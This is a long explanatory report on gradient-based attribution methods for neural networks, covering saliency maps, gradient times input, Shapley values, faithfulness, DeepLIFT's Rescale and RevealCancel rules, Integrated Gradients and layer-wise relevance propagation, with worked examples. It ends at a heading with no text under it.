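# Gradient-based attribution methods such as DeepLIFT: their cost, their theoretical guarantees and how faithful their explanations are

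## What does a gradient-based attribution method compute?

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a single output of a deep neural network. They give every input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a letter of DNA, an attribution score, which is one number for how much the feature contributed to that output. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use these maps to debug a model, and a doctor can use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presented DeepLIFT, which compares the activation of each unit in the network with its activation on a reference input and computes all the scores in one backward pass. Older and simpler methods use only the derivative of the output, and DeepLIFT is easiest to understand as a correction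 to them.

### The network and its gradient

For attribution, a network is a function that takes $N$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and returns one number for each class it can recognise. Layers of units lie between the input and the output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the units below it, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Computing the output from the input, layer by layer, is called a forward pass.

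The last step of a classifier converts its raw class scores, the logits, into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods usually explain the logit of a class rather than its probability, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) do in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave one reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images that maximise a class score. The probability of class $c$ is $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, where $S_c$ is its logit, so the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the logit for "cat" fell.

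An input's score can also change when the input does not, because a probability cannot exceed 1. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early account of DeepLIFT, gives an example that adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With both inputs at 0, the output is 0.5. When the first input rises to 100, the output is almost 1, so that input gets a score of 0.5. When the second also rises to 100, the output barely changes and the two inputs share the 0.5, which halves the first input's score. Before the sigmoid, each input contributes 100 to the sum.

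The gradient of a logit is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the logit changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. A backward pass computes the whole list at once by working from the output back to the input. It multiplies by the weight of each connection and the slope of each nonlinear function, and adds the results where several paths lead back to the same unit. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Training uses the same procedure to compute how to adjust the weights, whereas attribution keeps the weights fixed and carries the derivatives all the way back to the pixels.

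Simonyan and colleagues used these derivatives to define the saliency map, the first method in the family this report covers. They started with a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written as a list of numbers. In such a model, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image $I_0$, and the weights of that function are the derivatives at $I_0$. The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its derivative or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among its three colour channels. A small change to a pixel with high saliency changes the score a lot.

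Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. They built colour models of the foreground and background from the most and least salient pixels, used these to segment the object, and entered the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which was trained on labelled object positions while theirs was trained only on class labels. The result shows that large derivatives tend to fall on the object, but not that they fall on the part of the object the network uses.

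Taking the absolute value throws away the sign, and with it the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. The next method keeps the sign and multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input:}\qquad R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The product $R_i$ is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if $x_i$ were set to zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues note in the 2016 paper. The estimate is exact if the slope stays constant all the way down to zero. They also found that the resulting image maps were much clearer than plain saliency maps. Some of that clarity may come from the image itself. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out that multiplying by the image adds the image's own edges to the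 map, and that nobody knows how much of the sharpness comes from those edges.

The estimate fails where the slope is not constant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Much of the research on DeepLIFT and related methods is an attempt to handle this case correctly while still using a single backward pass.

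### Removing features instead

Perturbation methods are the obvious alternative. They remove or alter part of the input, run a new forward pass and record the change in the output. The simplest is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the probability dropped most when the square covered the wheel.

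Ancona and colleagues use a version that replaces one feature at a time with zero and takes the difference, $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]})$. Each score therefore measures the effect of that replacement without approximation. But each feature needs its own forward pass, and the scores depend on how much of the input is removed at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a single image with grey patches of different sizes, the scores concentrated on the main subject only with the larger patches.

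Another weakness of occlusion is that its scores can add up to more or less than the output when features interact. For example, if $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and both inputs are 1, removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. If $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ instead, removing either input leaves the output at 1, so both score 0 and the scores account for none of the output.

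The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a joint cost or payoff among several players, deals with both cases. Start with every feature absent, add the features one by one in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

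Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the product $x_1 x_2$, the output rises by 1 only when the second input is added, whichever input that is, so each gets ½. For the maximum, the output rises by 1 only when the first input is added, so each again gets ½. In both cases the scores now add up to the output.

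The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the scores depend heavily on the definition. One popular choice averages the model's output over all data points that share the values of the features present. This can give credit to a feature the model does not use, just because its values occur together with those of a feature it does use. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model that computes $y^2$ without using $x$, and data in which $x = 5$ occurs only with $y = 5$. Averaging gives $x$ half the credit. They also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. It used only three of its ten features, but the other seven received non-zero scores. They recommend instead setting an absent feature to its value in a fixed comparison input, so that a feature the model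 does not use always scores zero. Below, "Shapley value" has this second meaning unless stated otherwise.

### Two questions, two rankings

Saliency maps on one side, and gradient times input, occlusion and the Shapley value on the other, measure different things. Ancona and colleagues make the difference plain with an example that needs no network. Someone puts money into two investments, and a linear model predicts the total capital after ten years:

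$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, so $C$ is 115,000.

| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Gradient: return on one more dollar | 1.05 | 10 |
| Gradient × input: share of the final capital | 105,000 | 10,000 |

An extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much as one in the first, but most of the capital came from the first. The two features therefore rank in opposite orders depending on whether we measure the effect of a small change or the contribution to the total. Ancona and colleagues call these "local" and "global" attribution. Because the model is linear, gradient times input, occlusion and the Shapley value all give global attributions of 105,000 and 10,000. In a deep network their results differ, but they still aim to measure global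 attribution, as do DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan that averages the gradient over a straight line of inputs. The plain gradient measures local attribution, so it is well suited to finding which tiny change to an image would fool a classifier, but poorly suited to explaining why the classifier gave the label it did.

Only the second question needs a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", because a contribution is a difference between two points, while a rate of change is defined at a single point. The figures of 105,000 and 10,000 are measured from a baseline of investing nothing. If 95,000 dollars would have gone into the first investment anyway, then relative to that baseline the first contributed $1.05 \times 5{,}000 = 5{,}250$ and the second still contributed 10,000, so the ranking reverses. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the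 need for a baseline to how people assign blame, which involves considering what would have happened without the supposed cause.

Gradient times input implicitly uses an input of zero as its baseline, so its scores depend on what zero means in the input's units. If a model's output rises by 1 for every degree Celsius, the temperature scores 20 on a day of 20 degrees. If the same model takes Fahrenheit, with the weight adjusted to match, the score becomes $68 \times 5/9 \approx 37.8$, because zero Fahrenheit is much colder than zero Celsius. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from a fixed temperature, such as the freezing point of water, gives 20 on both scales. For images, a black picture is a common baseline, but many networks receive their images with the average training image already subtracted, and for those an input of zeros is that average image. Sarpong and Commey list other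 candidates, including a blurred copy of the input and random samples from the training data. They also show that, for the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, Integrated Gradients gives each input ½ from the baseline $(0, 0)$, but gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second from the baseline $(1, 0)$.

### Faithfulness

Every method above returns numbers for any network, but their quality as an explanation depends on their faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) refers to the model's behaviour on a particular input instead of its reasoning.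 The second wording is more modest and suits attribution scores better, since one number per feature can hardly describe a process.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. Testing whether people make better decisions with the explanations doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight is random.

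Inspecting the maps is no better, because a strange map can be correct. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses with high accuracy. The classifier was an older design, not a deep network, and the paper explained it with layer-wise relevance propagation, a backward-pass method related to DeepLIFT. The heatmap for "horse" lay mostly on the lower left corner of the picture, where there was no horse. That corner contained a source tag, a line of text found on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. Cutting out the tag weakened the prediction markedly, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". The strange map had correctly shown that the classifier relied on the tag. A reviewer who preferred maps that highlight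 the horse would have rejected it, which is the bias Ancona and colleagues warn of when people judge maps by eye.

The experiment with the tag settled the matter in that case, but usually there is no such distinct object to cut out. A strange map may then come from a strange model or from a bad attribution method, and the map alone doesn't show which. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could think of no empirical test that separated the two. They added that removing pixels introduces a third possible cause, because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data and its score may drop for that reason alone. Comparing the map with a box drawn around the object also fails. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the highest scores fall on the leaf, which the network may really have used.

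Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they measure faithfulness by proxy. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common proxies can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict for an altered input and the change that occurs. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's probability when only the highlighted words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better.

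An invented example shows how this happens for the last two. A model gives a film review a 0.6 probability of being positive if it contains "superb" or "brilliant" or both, and adds 0.3 if it contains "again". A review with all three words gets 0.9. One explanation highlights "superb", and another highlights "again".

| Highlighted word | Drop if only this word remains (lower is better) | Drop if this word goes (higher is better) |
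|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.3 | 0 |
| "again" | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Superb" is the better explanation by sufficiency, but "again" is better by comprehensiveness. Neither measure is wrong. They disagree because "superb" has more weight than "again", but "brilliant" can make up for it when "superb" is removed.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful leaves choices open, above all what an explanation claims about the model, and that evaluators must justify those choices for the intended use. For example, deleting whole patches of an image is a poor test of a saliency map, whose derivatives concern only small changes, but a much fairer test of gradient times input. The difficulty extends beyond attribution scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that also covers explanations in written language, still describes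 faithfulness as an open validation problem. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for a given model and task, or even for a given region of inputs.

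## How does DeepLIFT work, step by step?

DeepLIFT runs a backward pass that replaces each unit's slope with a ratio of two changes, both measured from the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues motivated this substitution in 2017 with two very small networks on which simpler methods go wrong.

### Saturation and thresholds

One of these networks extends the one-input example of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan to two inputs:

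$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$$

The output is 0 when both inputs are 0. It reaches 1 when they add up to 1 and stays there for larger sums, which is called saturation. At $(1, 1)$ both derivatives are zero, so gradient times input gives both inputs a score of zero. Occlusion handles the one-input version correctly but fails here because either input alone keeps the output at 1. It fails for the maximum of two inputs for the same reason.

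The other network is a single ReLU with a bias of −10, $y = \text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. Its output stays at 0 until $x$ passes 10, then rises smoothly. The gradient-times-input score jumps from 0 to just over 10 at that threshold, because the gradient switches from 0 to 1 and is multiplied by the whole of $x$. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore get very different scores. At $x = 10.01$, the output is 0.01 but the score is 10.01. The difference of −10 comes from the bias, which isn't shown on a heatmap because it isn't an input feature.

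### Differences, multipliers and the chain rule

DeepLIFT begins with a forward pass on the baseline, which gives every unit in the network a baseline activation. A forward pass on the actual input gives every unit its actual activation. For a unit $t$ with baseline activation $t^0$, the difference from baseline is $\Delta t = t - t^0$. The method divides this difference among the units $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that feed into $t$. Writing $C_{x_i \to t}$ for the contribution of $x_i$, it requires that

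$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{x_i \to t} = \Delta t$$

This is completeness, which the paper calls summation-to-delta, applied to every unit, not just the final output. It fixes only the total contribution, and DeepLIFT's rules for each type of layer determine how to divide that total among the unit's inputs.

The multiplier is the contribution divided by the change that made it:

$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{x \to t}}{\Delta x}$$

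A derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitely small change, whereas a multiplier covers the whole distance from the baseline to the input. Multipliers also combine in the same way as derivatives. If the inputs $x_i$ feed a layer of units $y_j$, which feed an output $z$, then

$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}$$

Multipliers combine across layers in the same form as the ordinary chain rule, so one backward pass can compute them for all inputs. Each input's attribution score is then its multiplier times its difference from the baseline.

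In the 2016 version of the method, Shrikumar and colleagues derived the chain rule from a principle of inheritance: a unit receives a share of the contribution of each unit above it, in proportion to how much of that unit's change it caused. The rule also carries completeness from single layers to the whole network. Multiplying by $\Delta x_i$ and summing over the inputs gives

$$\sum_i \Delta x_i\, m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{y_j \to z} \sum_i \Delta x_i\, m_{x_i \to y_j} = \sum_j m_{y_j \to z}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta z$$

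The middle step uses completeness at each $y_j$, and the last step uses it at $z$. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of layers.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule applies to weighted sums, which dense and convolutional layers compute. If $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the bias $b$ is the same for the baseline and the input, so it cancels and receives no share of the attribution. This leaves $\Delta y = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$. Each input contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$, and its multiplier is its weight $w_i$, which is also the ordinary gradient of $y$ with respect to $x_i$.

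The Rescale rule covers functions of a single input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. With only one input, completeness leaves no choice: the input must account for the whole change, so

$$m_{x \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

On a graph of the function, this ratio is the slope of the straight line from the baseline point to the actual point, whereas the derivative is the slope of the curve at the actual point. When $x$ is very close to its baseline value, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT instead uses the derivative, which the ratio approaches as $x$ nears the baseline.

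These two rules are enough to handle both examples. In the saturated network, call the sum inside the ReLU $u = 1 - i_1 - i_2$ and the ReLU's output $h$:

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \text{ReLU}(u)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from either input to $u$ is its weight, −1. From $u$ to $h$ it is $-1 / -2 = ½$, and from $h$ to $y$ it is again −1. The product is ½, and since each input has changed by 1, each scores 0.5. An ordinary backward pass uses a slope of 0 from $u$ to $h$ instead of ½, so both inputs get a gradient of 0. The DeepLIFT scores also equal the Shapley values, which are the same here as for the maximum of two inputs.

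For the threshold network, suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is $10 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The ReLU's input rises from −10 to $\varepsilon$, and its output rises from 0 to $\varepsilon$. The multiplier is $\varepsilon / (10 + \varepsilon)$, and multiplying it by the input's change of $10 + \varepsilon$ gives a score of $\varepsilon$. The score is now 0.01 at $x = 10.01$ and 1 at $x = 11$, with no jump at $x = 10$.

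### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale still goes wrong when inputs pull a unit in opposite directions. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

$$o = \min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$$

Suppose the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(3, 2)$, so the output is 2. The ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so its multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 3 to the ReLU, and the second contributes −2. Subtracting these from the direct path's contributions of 3 and 0 gives $i_1$ a score of $3 - 3 = 0$ and $i_2$ a score of $0 - (-2) = 2$. The smaller input gets all the credit, although setting either input to zero would make the output zero. Gradient times input gives the same scores. So does Integrated Gradients, because $i_2$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from $(0, 0)$ over which it averages the gradient.

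The trouble is that Rescale treats the ReLU's input as one change of +1, when it is really +3 and −2. RevealCancel keeps them apart. It splits the change in a unit's input into a positive part $\Delta x^+$, the sum of the terms that push it up, and a negative part $\Delta x^-$, the sum of those that push it down. The effect of the positive part depends on whether the negative part is already there, so the rule averages the two cases:

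$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\bigr]$$

The formula for $\Delta y^-$ is the same with the + and − superscripts swapped. The two formulas give the Shapley values for a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. The multiplier is then $\Delta y^+ / \Delta x^+$ for the positive part and $\Delta y^- / \Delta x^-$ for the negative part.

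For the minimum of 3 and 2, the ReLU would return 3 with the positive part alone, 0 with the negative part alone and 1 with both. Hence

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 2, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 3) = -1$$

The first input now scores $3 - 2 = 1$ and the second scores $0 - (-1) = 1$, so they share the output equally. They still do if the inputs are swapped, even though the ReLU then receives −1 and outputs 0, the same as at the baseline. Rescale would give the ReLU a multiplier of zero in this case, so no contribution would pass through it. RevealCancel is so named because it reveals the cancellation inside the unit.

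The positive and negative parts of a unit's change can cancel, making its total change zero. The Linear rule then passes half of the unit's weight to the positive side of the next unit and half to the negative side, so that the cancelling parts still count in the calculation.

RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley value, because it divides the positive and negative parts among their terms in proportion to size. Take $y = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 10)$ with $a = 11$, $b = 1$ and a baseline of zero. The output is 2. Both terms are positive, so RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale, assigning eleven twelfths of the output (about 1.83) to $a$ and the remaining 0.17 to $b$. To compute the Shapley values, we add the inputs in each order and average their effects. Adding $a$ first raises the output by 1, and adding $b$ then raises it by another 1. Adding $b$ first changes nothing, and adding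 $a$ then raises the output by 2. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

RevealCancel can also add noise. Suppose a ReLU responds only when its input rises more than 2 above the baseline, and smaller rises are meaningless. If the input has a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −2.5, the total is 0.5 and the unit outputs zero. Rescale assigns zero to both parts. RevealCancel assigns them +0.5 and −0.5, because the positive part would have produced an output of 1 on its own. The arithmetic is the same as in the minimum network when its ReLU outputs zero, but there we wanted to see those hidden contributions. No formula can distinguish the two cases, so the choice of rule depends on what the units in a layer do. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale where a unit that outputs zero is likely to have received only noise.

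### Logits and the softmax adjustment

DeepLIFT usually explains a class's logit rather than its probability, because under completeness the inputs' scores for a probability would shrink as more evidence arrives, as in the sigmoid example.

Logits bring a problem of their own when the last step is a softmax, the function that turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. Adding the same number $a$ to every logit changes no probability:

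$$\frac{e^{S_c + a}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + a}} = \frac{e^a e^{S_c}}{e^a \sum_k e^{S_k}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A feature that raises all logits equally thus has no effect on the prediction, yet it gets a large score for each of them. The remedy is to subtract the feature's mean contribution over all $n$ classes:

$$C'_{x \to c} = C_{x \to c} - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{x \to k}$$

Suppose, for instance, that a network distinguishes dogs, cats and horses:

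| | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, contribution to the logit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Feature A, after subtracting the mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature B, contribution to the logit | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Feature B, after subtracting the mean | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Before the adjustment, the two features look equally important for "dog". The adjusted scores show that A does nothing and that B counts against "horse". The adjustment doesn't change the differences between classes, so you don't need it to compare two classes.

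A related correction applies to DNA, which networks usually receive as four numbers per position, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Because the four numbers always add up to 1, subtracting a constant from their four weights and adding it to the bias leaves the output for every real sequence unchanged. It does change the scores when the baseline is all zeros, because a letter's contribution to a first-layer unit is then its weight. In the 2016 version, Shrikumar and colleagues stopped the scores from depending on this arbitrary constant by making each set of four weights average zero.

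### The original experiments

The 2017 paper tested DeepLIFT on handwritten digits and on simulated DNA. For the digits, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They then tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. Each method scored every pixel for the original class and for the target class. The researchers erased the pixels whose scores most favoured the original class over the target, up to 157 pixels, or a fifth of the image. They left out any pixel that did not favour the original class. Over 1,000 test images, they measured how much the logit of the target class rose relative to that of the original class.

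DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best among the backward-pass methods, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and increasing its integration steps from 5 to 10 made no real difference. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and thresholds are rarely a problem on MNIST. If so, RevealCancel's advantage there came from how it handles opposing inputs, not from fixing the two problems that motivated DeepLIFT. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass, did poorly. The test put it at a disadvantage because choosing between two digits requires evidence against a class as well as for it. The test also favored DeepLIFT, because erased pixels take the value of the black background, which was DeepLIFT's baseline.

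The DNA task used the motifs of two proteins that regulate genes, GATA1 and TAL1. A motif is a short pattern of letters that such a protein binds to. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each motif, so the correct answer was known. Equal shares of the sequences contained both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1 and neither. They trained one network to predict whether a sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both. The baseline at every position was the background frequency of the four letters.

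A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the TAL1 question and low scores for the GATA1 question, and its scores should rise with the strength of the match. For the question about both, each motif should score higher when the other is present. The methods failed in different ways:

- Guided Backpropagation times input gave TAL1 motifs positive scores for the GATA1 question, and did not score motifs higher when they occurred together.
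- Gradient times input, like Guided Backpropagation times input, jumped suddenly at a certain strength of match and hardly distinguished between matches above it. Weak chance matches could therefore score far too high, which is the threshold problem in practice.
- Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 motif a score of zero or less for the question about both, even though both motifs were present.

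We would expect the last failure from the minimum example, since an output that requires two motifs behaves much like a minimum. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed it. Using RevealCancel in every layer made the scores noisier, so the best combination was Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is because the convolutional layers act as motif detectors, and a detector that doesn't activate has probably received only noise. Even with the best combination, a motif's score fell when the sequence contained several copies of it, because the credit was divided among them.

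Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) later found a smaller advantage for RevealCancel on more realistic data, in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models in Regulatory Genomics*. They started from real human sequences in five cell lines, kept the known motifs in their original positions and shuffled everything else. The sequences labelled negative also contained motifs, so a network had to learn which combinations and positions mattered. They measured how well each method's scores picked out the letters in motifs.

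DeepLIFT tended to do best in this test, but Rescale in all layers did about as well as the combination with RevealCancel. The combination was slightly ahead on one of the two network designs, but changing the baseline made a much larger difference. Integrated Gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input. Using 10 or 20 steps gave nearly identical results, so too few steps were not the cause. Prakash and colleagues suspect the straight-line path from the baseline to the input, because the inputs along it contain fractions of letters and the network was never trained on such inputs. They found that the logit could move away from its final value along this path. Integrated Gradients also failed to beat gradient times input on MNIST, but apparently for a different reason, which is that there was little saturation for it to correct.

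### What current software computes

Most people who run DeepLIFT today run only the Linear and Rescale rules. According to the documentation page Captum's *DeepLift*, the version in Captum, a widely used library for explaining PyTorch models, supports only Rescale, and RevealCancel is planned for a later release. The baseline is all zeros unless the user supplies another. Captum runs the input and the baseline through the network together, then replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of output change to input change during the backward pass. It uses the ordinary slope when the input change is below $10^{-10}$. It does not subtract the mean over classes, so users who want that adjustment have to make it themselves.

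The original code does include RevealCancel. Its guide, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, gives Rescale in convolutional layers and RevealCancel in dense layers as the default for DNA. But the lab tested this code only with old versions of Keras and TensorFlow, and refers users with unsupported networks to Captum, DeepExplain or DeepSHAP. Neither DeepExplain nor DeepSHAP has RevealCancel. All three packages override the gradient of individual operations, and Kundaje Lab explains that RevealCancel is hard to implement that way. An ordinary backward pass carries one number per unit, while RevealCancel needs one for the positive part and one for the negative. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) presents an R package that offers both rules, with Rescale as the default.

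Neither rule covers max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several activations. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT assigned the entire change in the maximum to the unit that is largest for the actual input. This fails if, for example, two units have activations of 5 and 3 at the baseline and 1 and 3 for the input. The maximum falls from 5 to 3, but the second unit, which is now the largest, has not changed, so no multiplier can make it account for the fall. Captum assigns a fall in the maximum to the unit that was largest at the baseline, and a rise to the unit that is largest for the input. Products of two units, which occur in gates and attention layers, need another rule.

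Such special cases make the scores depend on how a programmer wrote the network. If the code calls PyTorch's built-in minimum function on the inputs 3 and 2, Captum splits the credit evenly and gives each input a score of 1. If the code builds the same minimum from a ReLU, Captum applies Rescale and the scores are 0 and 2.

Completeness lets a program catch some mistakes by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the actual change in output. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the genomics library tangermeme, explains that implementations usually keep a list of nonlinear operations and treat everything else as linear, so a custom layer missing from the list produces wrong scores. In a model that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds, one unlisted layer left gaps of 0.66 to 1.40 between the total score and the change in output. Splitting the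 layer and adding its nonlinear part to the list shrank the gaps to about one ten-millionth, which is rounding error. The check only tests the total, so for the minimum of 3 and 2, it accepts scores of 0 and 2 as well as scores of 1 and 1.

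## How are Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation related to DeepLIFT?

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a line of inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) redistributes the output backward through the network, layer by layer, without explicitly using gradients. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's best-known rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are both equivalent to an ordinary backward pass in which a different number replaces each unit's slope. Writing the methods in this form makes it easy to see that they give identical scores in some networks and where they differ.

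### Integrated Gradients

Let $x^0$ be the baseline and $S_c$ the logit. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i^0) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\bigl(x^0 + \alpha (x - x^0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to $x$, and the integral is the average derivative along that line. Completeness follows from the chain rule. The rate at which the output changes with $\alpha$ is the sum over features of $(x_i - x_i^0)$ times the derivative with respect to $x_i$, and integrating that rate gives the total change in the output.

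In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x_i^0)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c\bigl(x^0 + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x^0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the saturating network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from baseline to input and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of $2 \times ½ = 1$, which is the whole change in output. Approximating the integral with a one-step sum uses only the slope at $x = 2$, which is the same as gradient times input and gives 0. A five-step sum uses the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at only the first two points, so the score is 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the integral.

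### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues proposed LRP in 2015. It assigns each unit a number called its relevance. The output being explained starts with a relevance equal to its own value, and all other outputs start with zero. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units below it, in proportion to what each of them put into its weighted sum. If unit $j$ receives $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$, the epsilon rule is

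$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable when $z_j$ is close to zero.

The denominator includes the bias $b_j$, but no input feature receives the bias's share of the relevance. In the threshold network $y = \text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 11$, both $z$ and the output are 1, so the input's score is $11/1 \times 1 = 11$ and the remaining −10 goes to the bias. Koenen and Wright call this relevance absorption and note that DeepLIFT avoids it because the bias cancels.

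### The common form

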